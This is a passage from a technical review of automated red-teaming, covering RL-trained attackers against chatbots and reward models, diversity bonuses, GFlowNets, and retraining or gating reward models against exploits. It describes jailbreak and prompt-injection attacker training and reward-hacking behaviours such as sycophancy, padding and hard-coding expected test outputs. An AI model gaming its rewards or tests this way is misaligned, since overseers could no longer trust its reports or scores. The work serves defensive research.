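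*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes early experiments in which researchers trained a model for a single goal, using an automatic detector's output as the reward. The attacks were usually simpler than those from training on many goals, and the model more often exploited the detector, whose output then no longer measured the intended goal. Perez and colleagues advise using an unreliable classifier only to pick out candidates for other classifiers or people to check.

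An adversary against a reward model is meant to find the scorer's mistakes, so the danger lies in mistakes in the quality signal. Suppose the target gives a good answer a score of 1.0, and Adv-RM's second reward model wrongly gives it −3.0. At a weight of 10, this answer earns 31 points, while the answer with nonsense in the middle from the earlier example earned 21.4. The adversary could collapse onto good answers that the second model scores too low. Anyone reading a few responses would notice, but only after the training run had used its 192 GPU-hours.

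### Rewarding novelty

The most obvious remedy is to give the attacker extra reward for outputs unlike its earlier ones. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of malicious instructions hidden in the material that AI agents read, attackers can earn this bonus by rewording a few strategies. Attackers trained this way stopped improving their coverage of attacks held back for testing. The study's own method keeps a record of strategies that have worked and rewards attacks that the record doesn't cover. Each successful attack is added to the record, so repeating its strategy earns less reward.

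The bonuses themselves go back to Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. Their red-team model maximizes the average of

R(y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) − λ₀ · log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

Here x is the prompt the model writes, and R(y) is the classifier's score for the chatbot's reply. The log π(x) term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the model was unlikely to write and so keeps its output more random. B₁ falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and B₂ falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs.

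In the example with rewards of 3.0 and 2.5, the second exploit becomes the better choice once repetition has reduced the first one's novelty bonus by more than half a point. Training then favors the second exploit, provided the adversary has written it at least once, which the entropy bonus makes more likely.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 (137 million parameters) as the red-team model. When the chatbot's task was to continue film reviews, the bonuses led to about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with much more varied prompts. On instruction-following tasks, the bonuses improved both the red-team model's success and the variety of its prompts. Another method, which rewarded variety in the chatbot's replies, did little to vary the prompts.

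These results cover every prompt written during training, which is sensible if the goal is to collect exploits. They don't show that the final model still used a variety of exploits, because a model that used one at a time and switched every hundred steps would also score well.

Later comparisons were less favorable to the novelty method. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested it on two chatbots with safety training, Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat. The method found no prompt that led either chatbot to give a reply with a toxicity score above 0.2. Hong and colleagues had reported success against a Llama 2 model, so the outcome evidently depends on the setup, perhaps including the classifier. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an extra reward for diversity improved both success and variety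 in some runs, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

A novelty bonus is hard to tune because it also rewards novel failures. If the bonus is too small, the attacker keeps repeating its best exploit, but if it is too large, the attacker can get more reward from strange prompts that fail than from another successful exploit.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the practice of maximizing average reward. The average is highest when the policy always gives its single best output, and a KL penalty only pushes against this. The paper proposes dividing each output's reward by the probability that the policy gives to that output. (That probability has to count as a constant when the algorithm computes the gradient. Otherwise the average is simply the sum of all the rewards,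 which no policy can change.)

Suppose the adversary writes the exploit worth 3.0 in 90 percent of its responses and the one worth 2.5 in the other 10 percent. The rescaled rewards, each divided by the exploit's frequency, are 3.3 and 25, so training now favors the rarer exploit. The rescaled rewards are equal, at 5.5, when the adversary writes the first exploit about 55 percent of the time and the second about 45 percent, which matches the 1.2 to 1 ratio of the original rewards.

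This works with two outputs, but a language model can write an enormous number. If there were also 1,000 useless responses with a reward of 0.1 each, their rewards would total 100, and the two exploits would make up only about 5 percent of the output. A practical method therefore has to exaggerate differences in reward somewhat.

Lee and colleagues do this with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model that learns to produce outputs with probabilities proportional to their rewards. They define the reward of a prompt x as

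R(x) = e^(T(x)/β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

T(x) is the average log probability that the classifier assigns to "toxic" for the chatbot's replies. The second factor favors natural text, and γ controls how strongly. When γ is 1, sampling in proportion to R(x) weights each prompt by its starting probability times e^(T/β). This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, so this method also exaggerates small differences when β is small. When Lee and colleagues varied β between 0.01 and 1, the GFlowNet lost either much of its diversity or much of its success.

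The more important difference is in the training. For each prompt, the GFlowNet minimizes

( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

where Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Since this formula applies to any prompt, whichever version of the model wrote it, Lee and colleagues could store earlier prompts and train on them repeatedly. An exploit that turned up only once could thus influence many later updates, which helps with the problem of rare exploits.

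Their second stage deals with unequal rewards. They collected all the first-stage prompts that passed thresholds for toxicity and natural wording, then trained a new copy of the starting model to imitate them. Every prompt had the same weight, so exploits with rewards of 3.0 and 2.5 would count equally if both passed.

The table shows how often prompts drew replies classified as toxic by Llama-Guard, which also supplied the training reward. The attackers trained only against Gemma-2b-it, and the figures are averages over five runs of 1,024 prompts.

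| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, no training | 18% | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning had the best result on the model it trained against, but its prompts were almost identical and failed completely on nine of the ten other chatbots that Lee and colleagues tried. The GFlowNet by itself did worse on Gemma-2b-it than prompting with examples, so most of the success came from the imitation stage. That stage still depended on prompts from the GFlowNet, which collected 9,021 usable ones against Llama-2-7b-chat, while the novelty method collected none. The two stages took less than two days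 in total, compared with more than five for ordinary reinforcement learning.

GFlowNets can collapse too, especially when rewards are noisy, as Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stable-GFlowNet*. One source of instability is the constant Z, which the model must estimate during training. They remove Z by comparing prompts in pairs, because it is the same for both and cancels out. Their method also masks comparisons that noise might have distorted and adds a term that steers the model away from gibberish. They report better and more diverse attacks.

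Some of these features would have to change for an attack on a reward model. Noise should be less of a problem, because a reward model normally gives the same response the same score, while a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. Gibberish is one of the exploits the adversary needs to find, so a term that penalizes it, such as the second factor in the reward used by Lee and colleagues, would keep the adversary from finding some of the worst faults.

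### Setting varied goals first

Another approach is to train for several goals at once. *AED* (2025) did this in simulated traffic, where adversarial vehicles try to make a driving program fail. A language model wrote three reward functions, each aimed at a different type of failure. Training with all three found all or nearly all of the failure types, while an earlier method that reused a single handwritten reward typically found one or two, even after several rounds. Changing the reward evidently widens the search more than repeating it with the same reward, though the researchers had named the failure types in advance.

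Training a language-model adversary on many goals doesn't guarantee diverse attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, successful attacks from the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, were slightly more varied than those from the best trained models. But among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, so success and diversity don't always trade off.

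The most detailed test of varied goals is by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first generated thousands of specific goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether an attack had achieved it and an example attack, which was usually ineffective. The red-team model then trained on all of them. In the fullest version, it made several attempts at each goal and could see its previous ones. The reward multiplied four scores:

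success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity score applied only to the first attempt at a goal, and the difference score only to later ones. Because the scores are multiplied, an attempt can't get a high combined score if any one of them is low. An attempt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30.

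The researchers wanted the model to change its tactics as well as its subject, so they removed the part of each attack's embedding that the goals' embeddings could account for and compared what was left. This appears in the table as "style diversity". The table's results are averages over three models per method, all attacking GPT-4 Turbo. An attack counts as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier scores the reply above 0.5.

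| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, several attempts, new style rewarded | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but its style diversity was almost ten times as high. Results varied widely between runs, and the novelty method's success rate had an error margin of 42 percentage points.

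The goals contributed less than the method's name suggests. Much of the diversity seems to have come from the requirement to resemble a varied set of examples. Half of the success score came from the moderation classifier, which was easier to satisfy than the specific questions, and the red-team models often ignored their goals. Measured by the specific questions, attacks succeeded 15 percent of the time with single attempts and 3 percent with several. When Beutel and colleagues trained models to plant unwanted instructions in web pages and other outside data, they measured success only by the specific question, and this problem disappeared. Average success rates were between 32 and 42 percent, compared with 2 percent for prompting alone.

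A version for reward models could use goals such as "repeat the user's question", "flatter the user" or "put nonsense in the middle", with a separate check for each. This would show which of these faults a reward model has. Finding an exploit that neither a person nor a language model had thought to list would still require a more open search.

### What diversity measures miss

The usual measures of diversity can give conflicting results for the same set of attacks. In Tava's fixed-chatbot run, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request fell from 0.211 to 0.108. But a measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within a few percent of its starting value of 0.95, where 1 means that two texts share no such sequences. Almost any two texts share few three-word sequences, so this measure was already near its maximum and a change of strategy could hardly affect it.

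Embedding distance can also misstate diversity. Longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings, and in that run the average length rose from 221 to 418 characters. Tava's correction for length raised the final diversity from 0.52 to 0.57 of its original value, and from 0.71 to 0.84 in the run with half the learning rate. Extra text can also increase measured diversity. Beutel and colleagues found that their model could look more diverse by adding arbitrary text to its attacks, which is why the reward includes brevity. They also note that attacks trained with the novelty bonus seemed varied by their metrics but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

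Counting near-duplicates misses attacks that share a template but differ in their details. By the end of Tava's three earlier runs, total diversity had fallen by almost 40 percent, but only 13 to 21 percent of attacks counted as near-duplicates.

A count of distinct strategies is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the count depends on how the categories are defined. Tava assigned each successful attack to the most similar of seven descriptions, such as role play or hypothetical framing. One run ended with 79 percent of its successes in a single category, while another had four categories with 17 to 32 percent each. Both runs lost almost the same amount of embedding diversity. A model can use several strategies and still write nearly the same attack each time it uses a given one.

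None of these measures is very informative unless it is calculated only on successful attacks. In one test by Lee and colleagues, prompts from the novelty method had a higher average embedding distance than those from the GFlowNet (0.85 versus 0.68), but none of the novelty prompts worked.

Diversity scores can misrepresent how many exploits an adversary has found. An adversary that only repeats the user's prompt produces responses as varied as the prompts, so a comparison across prompts would show high diversity for a single exploit. Comparing several responses to the same prompt would reveal the repetition. That check fails for gibberish, because two responses may have no words in common even though they exploit the same fault. Someone still has to read a sample of responses and decide how many different faults they exploit.

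### Untested on reward models

None of the experiments with novelty bonuses, GFlowNets or varied goals described here attacked a reward model directly. The closest work is by Juneja and colleagues, who use KL and entropy terms to train an adversary against a process reward model. They argue that these terms prevent collapse, but their argument is the proof discussed above, which concerns the optimum and doesn't show how many exploits an adversary finds.

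Adv-RM's reward, as Bukharin and colleagues describe it, has no term for diversity. They collect examples throughout training, so their data may include exploits that the adversary tried before it settled on one. Collecting examples this way resembles the first stage of the GFlowNet method, but nothing in Adv-RM encourages the adversary to keep searching. They describe one typical weakness for each of the three published reward models, which could be because the adversary collapsed onto one exploit or because each reward model has one fault much worse than the rest.

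A novelty bonus would be easy to add to Adv-RM, but it would have to be large. At a weight of 10, rewards for different exploits can easily differ by several points, so a bonus of half a point would rarely change which exploit the adversary settles on.

Developers could also train several adversaries from different random seeds, since chance affects which exploit an adversary settles on. If a reward model had four exploits and each adversary was equally likely to settle on any of them, training four adversaries would take 768 GPU-hours and uncover 2.7 of the exploits on average. If one exploit were much easier to find than the others, all four adversaries would probably settle on it.

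## Does retraining on the exploits make a reward model robust?

Developers can pair each of an adversary's exploits with a better answer and train the reward model to prefer that answer. In published experiments, this delays over-optimization and stops the attack that produced the exploits. But the retrained model may still have other serious faults, and finding them requires a new search.

### From exploits to preference pairs

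In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial response that passes their filter with an ordinary response from the starting policy, and label the ordinary one as better. They choose an ordinary response that the target scores above its average for the prompt, so that the preferred answer isn't a poor one. The target scores the adversarial response higher still, so it ranks every pair incorrectly.

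No annotator checks the labels, which saves money but probably lets in some mistakes. When people judged Adv-RM's attacks on the two Nemotron reward models, in about a fifth of the pairs they did not prefer the ordinary response. The filter may make the training pairs more reliable than that.

Adv-RM adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch on the mixture. In the next round, an adversary attacks the new model, and Adv-RM adds those exploits to the data too. All the retrained models had 8 billion parameters and were built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The much larger published models that Adv-RM attacked were not retrained this way.

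Retraining mainly let policies train for longer without getting worse. In the experiment with human preference data, policies trained against the retrained model stayed better than their starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. In the synthetic setting, the gold reward peaked only slightly higher than with ordinary training, but it hardly declined afterwards. A developer who could already tell when to stop training would therefore gain little from the extra 448 GPU-hours, but few can, because it requires a trustworthy measure of quality.

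Bukharin and colleagues found that a method requiring much less compute came fairly close to Adv-RM. It adds training pairs in which the worse response is an answer to a different prompt, so it needs no adversary. Policies trained with Adv-RM were still more stable, but developers could use both methods.

On the original RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, the retrained model scored only slightly higher than the ordinary one (83.99 versus 83.29). It did better on difficult chat comparisons (64.0 versus 61.2) and reasoning (90.7 versus 89.4), but slightly worse on easy chat comparisons (96.1 versus 97.2). The researchers had also used RewardBench to decide which checkpoint of each model to keep, so these scores aren't an independent test.

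Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs aren't very diverse and that the reward model overfits to them. An adversary that had collapsed to a single exploit would cause this problem. If 5,000 pairs all feature an answer that repeats the prompt, the last 4,000 teach the model little about other faults, and it may learn a crude rule such as marking down any answer that quotes the question.

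### What a failed attack can show

After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM's attack no longer worked, and further rounds barely improved the policies. How much this proves depends partly on whether each round used a new adversary.

Bukharin and colleagues don't specify whether the adversary restarted from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each round or continued from the previous one. Their total of 672 GPU-hours is enough for two full adversary runs, which is consistent with a restart but doesn't prove it. Testing the twice-retrained model would have required a third run, which the total doesn't appear to include.

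Restarting the adversary is a stricter test than continuing from the previous round. A continued adversary would begin with exploits that the reward model had just been retrained to penalize, and it might no longer produce anything else. But even a restarted adversary would use the same reward and the same kind of quality signal.

Suppose the target overrates ten kinds of bad response, and the second reward model correctly gives four of them low scores. Two rounds of retraining could remove those four. The next attack would fail even though six faults remained, because the adversary gets no reward for exploits that both models rate highly. If the developers also retrained the second model on the same pairs, the two models would probably become more alike, and the attack would miss even more of the remaining faults.

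The search can also stall for reasons unrelated to the target's quality. If the retrained target scores all the adversary's early nonsense below the threshold, the adversary's reward depends only on the target's score, which pushes it toward better answers. There may still be exploits above the threshold that the adversary never produces.

A failed attack of this kind is good evidence that retraining removed the faults that the method had been finding. It is weak evidence about other attacks. Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's retrained models against standard attacks such as word swaps, and their own results suggest that this matters. They trained reward models to resist several kinds of edit by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

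w · max(0, R(x, y′) − R(x, y))²

Here y′ is an edited copy of response y, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the edit raises the score. The edits included misspellings, token swaps chosen with gradients, and inserted unrelated sentences. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Combining methods could give better protection, sometimes even better than training only against the tested attack. Policies trained against the resulting reward models also exploited them less.

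### Retraining compared with gating

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and reduce its score whenever a response looks like an exploit. Beigi and colleagues do this with a detector, a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. During policy training, the reward becomes

R_gated = R · A^γ

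where γ controls how severely suspicion counts. In one test on high-scoring responses, the detector gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ at 2, a response at 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4 percent. The reward model's own scores hardly differed, averaging 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits.

The formula only makes sense for positive rewards. If a suspicious response scored −2, multiplying by 0.04 would raise its reward to −0.08. Since a reward model's scores have no natural zero, developers have to rescale them before using a gate like this.

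The detector learns from the Hacker, the adversary described earlier, which tries to raise the reward model's score without looking suspicious. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, so Beigi and colleagues rank them by

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the one annotators preferred, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected response to the Hacker's and the other from the rejected response to the preferred one. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they're at right angles. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 3. G is then 1, and S is 0 if the directions match and 1 if they're at right angles. A high S means the response gained its score in an unusual way.

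The Hacker and the detector train in alternation, and the detector also trains on stored exploits it previously missed, so that it doesn't forget them. The detector is then frozen, and an ordinary policy trains on the gated reward.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Code gaming is the share of programs that GPT-4 classified as cheating on visible tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

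| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO with the original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's data | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Gated reward | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Plain PPO raised sycophancy by 33.5 percentage points. Retraining on the Hacker's data prevented about 73 percent of that rise, and gating prevented 93 percent. For code gaming, retraining prevented 46 percent of the rise and gating prevented 73 percent. Retraining also lowered helpfulness by nearly nine points, while gating barely lowered it.

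Adv-RM and retraining on the Hacker's data both retrain the reward model, but they use exploits from different sources. Retraining on the Hacker's exploits worked better, by 4.5 points on sycophancy and 4.1 on code gaming. This fits Beigi and colleagues' explanation that Adv-RM does worse because its two reward models share biases, such as favoring flattery.

The larger gap, between retraining and gating, is harder to explain. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually get around a reward model that was retrained once, whereas the detector acts throughout the policy's training. But the detector is frozen during that training, so it can't adapt to new exploits either. It may have done better because it was trained over many rounds against a changing Hacker. It also had extra information, because the researchers checked its examples of genuine responses against measures of true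 task performance. A fairer comparison would give the reward model the same checked examples and several rounds of retraining.

The ablations show how much the detector depends on the exploits it learns from. Without filtering the Hacker's responses, sycophancy was 40.3 percent and code gaming 27.9 percent, both still lower than with retraining. With randomly chosen negative examples, the figures rose to 49.2 and 39.6 percent. Raising γ kept reducing exploitation, but beyond 2 or 3 it also suppressed good responses.

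Detectors also worked much less well on unfamiliar exploits. Beigi and colleagues measure this by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random genuine response above a random exploit. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Detectors averaged 0.82 on the kind of exploit they were trained on. The error rates of 4 to 9 percent that the paper also reports must come from a different set of responses, because rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85. Detectors trained on sycophancy recognized padded answers fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between either of these and code gaming. A gate trained on sycophancy alone reduced code gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6 percent.

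Learning to exploit seemed to generalize more easily than learning to detect exploits. A Hacker trained only to game coding tests was sycophantic in 58.7 percent of cases, up from 36.2 percent, although its training did not directly reward sycophancy. A developer who trains a detector on the one exploit they have seen may therefore face others that the detector barely recognizes.

The method took about 72 hours on eight Nvidia A40 processors, or 576 GPU-hours. Adv-RM took slightly more, 672 GPU-hours, on faster processors.

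### Hardening a process reward model

Juneja and colleagues trained an attacker, the generator, together with its target, a process reward model. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution to a problem in MATH, a public set of competition problems, and rewrites it as a wrong one. The process reward model then classifies the step, earning +1 if the classification is right and −1 if it is wrong. Both models are built on Llama-3.1-8B. They take turns, each training for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the process reward model's training data is correct steps, and the other half comes from current and earlier versions of the generator.

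The labels come from a program that compares the rewritten step with the original. It first checks that the new step is a plausible variant, meaning that it is between half and twice as long as the original and has similar but not identical wording. It then tests whether the two steps are algebraically equivalent, whether they give the same numerical values, and whether the new step breaks a rule, for example by dividing by zero or mixing up units. This avoids the need for a second reward model, but it limits the attack to errors that can be made by altering a known solution.

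One problem in the paper shows how the attacks changed during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance that the next roll is a 2. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly calculated the chance as 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the plain average and got 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because an odd first roll is only half as likely as an even one.

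Each player maximizes its average reward, minus a KL penalty and plus an entropy bonus, both with a weight of 0.01. Juneja and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They also argue that the players will approach it quickly, but this argument has a gap. The two extra terms make each player's own problem well behaved, but convergence also depends on how much each player's reward changes with the other's moves, and a weight of 0.01 is small next to rewards of 1. In a footnote, they say they don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice. Even at an equilibrium, the process reward model could accept many wrong steps.

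The main test measured how well the process reward model guided other language models, which could make up to five attempts at each step. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, a method that gets its training labels from a tree search, but the individual gains in their table average 2.3 points. Accuracy was just under a point lower on problems from MATH, the source of the training data, and 1.6 to 5.2 points higher on the four other mathematics benchmarks. So the adversarial errors seem to have helped mostly on unfamiliar problems.

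They also trained a policy, Gemma-3-12B, using the process reward model together with a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy on MATH problems reached 86.8 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for ReST-MCTS and 80.0 percent with the final-answer reward alone. On JEEBench, which draws on an Indian engineering entrance exam, the results were 58.6, 51.6 and 48.2 percent, in the same order. This is encouraging, but the reward for correct answers would also have discouraged empty or wrong solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how robust the process reward model would be alone.

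In the same paper, an adaptation of Adv-RM did much worse than the new method. With the 120-billion-parameter solver, it averaged 76.1 percent across the five benchmarks, compared with about 83 percent for the new method. But Adv-RM was designed for scoring whole responses, and Juneja and colleagues had to use different training data, so the result is only weak evidence of how well Adv-RM works in its original setting.

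The trained model's remaining faults reflected the generator's limits. The model accepted a proof that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs don't alternate from term to term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely wrote solutions that use a theorem without meeting its conditions. A larger generator also improved the results more than a larger process reward model did. Training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS.

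### Updating the reward while the policy trains

Retrained reward models and frozen detectors both stop changing before the final policy starts training. Another option is to keep updating the reward as the policy changes.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) trains a policy to play chords along with a musician. A second network, the discriminator, keeps learning to tell the policy's chords from those in a dataset of real music. If D is its estimate that a sequence is real, the policy receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D), which is 0.1 when D is 0.1 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. Unrealistic chords that exploit the main reward therefore earn less of this extra reward. However, the changing reward can destabilize training, and in a chatbot the method could penalize an unusual answer that may be the best one.

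Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use written rules instead. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one new penalty to a list each time, and a smaller model checks every response against the list. The reward is

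R − 0.5 · (number of penalties that apply)

They tested this on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter policy acting as a counselor. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. With the reward model alone, the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in the 200-step run. About 60 percent of its replies began with "Okay". With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 late in training. GLM 5.2 also served as the benchmark's judge, which could have biased the scores toward a policy trained on its own rules. However, the gap was similar with another judge, Kimi K3 (3.59 against 4.05 late in training).

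Retraining can penalize an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it. The policy and reward model may also adapt to each other without improving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that they may settle into a new form of exploitation that is harder to detect, and it treats human preference data from outside the training loop as a necessary check.

### Attacking the hardened system again

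Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining could replace the penalties. They built about 15,000 pairs from the responses collected during training. In each pair, the better response triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter, while the worse response triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones, trained a new reward model on the combined set, and trained new policies against it.

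Policies still learned to exploit the new reward model, which was about as accurate as the old one on held-out pairs (78.6 percent, up from 78.5). With the new reward model alone, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. In a run with penalties, GLM 5.2 produced a list that was mostly different from the first one. Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other exploits after developers correct the known ones.

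The renewed decline is stronger evidence for this than the new list, because a second run against the original reward model might also have produced a somewhat different list. The researchers did not run that control. When they used the original reward model to train a policy on multi-turn conversations, only some of the penalties were the same as before.

The way they built the pairs may also have contributed. If GLM 5.2 failed to detect an exploit, the response would receive no penalty and could easily score in the top quarter. The new reward model would then learn to prefer it. Adv-RM also uses the target's scores to choose the preferred responses, but the problem is milder because those responses come from the starting policy, which hasn't yet learned to exploit anything.

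The four hardened systems faced quite different opponents afterwards:

| Hardened system | Later training against it | Quality signal in that training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model retrained twice with Adv-RM | An adversary of the same kind | A second reward model, as before |
| Reward model with the frozen detector of Beigi and colleagues | An ordinary policy | None |
| Process reward model of Juneja and colleagues | An ordinary policy | None for finding exploits; correct answers earned extra reward |
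| Reward model retrained by Baldo and colleagues | Ordinary policies, with and without penalties | None, or the written penalties |

None of the four was tested against a new adversary with a different quality signal. Beigi and colleagues argue that a detector trained against a Hacker should withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training, and their results support this. But a new Hacker could train against the finished detector to look for responses it wrongly accepts.

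One suitable test for a reward model retrained with Adv-RM would be the scrambled-vocabulary attack of Zhang and colleagues, which doesn't rely on a second reward model. Another would be a sneaky prover, which could use problems with known answers to find persuasive errors that both of Adv-RM's reward models accept. Either attack should also be run against the reward model from before retraining, because an attack that failed on both versions wouldn't show whether retraining had helped.
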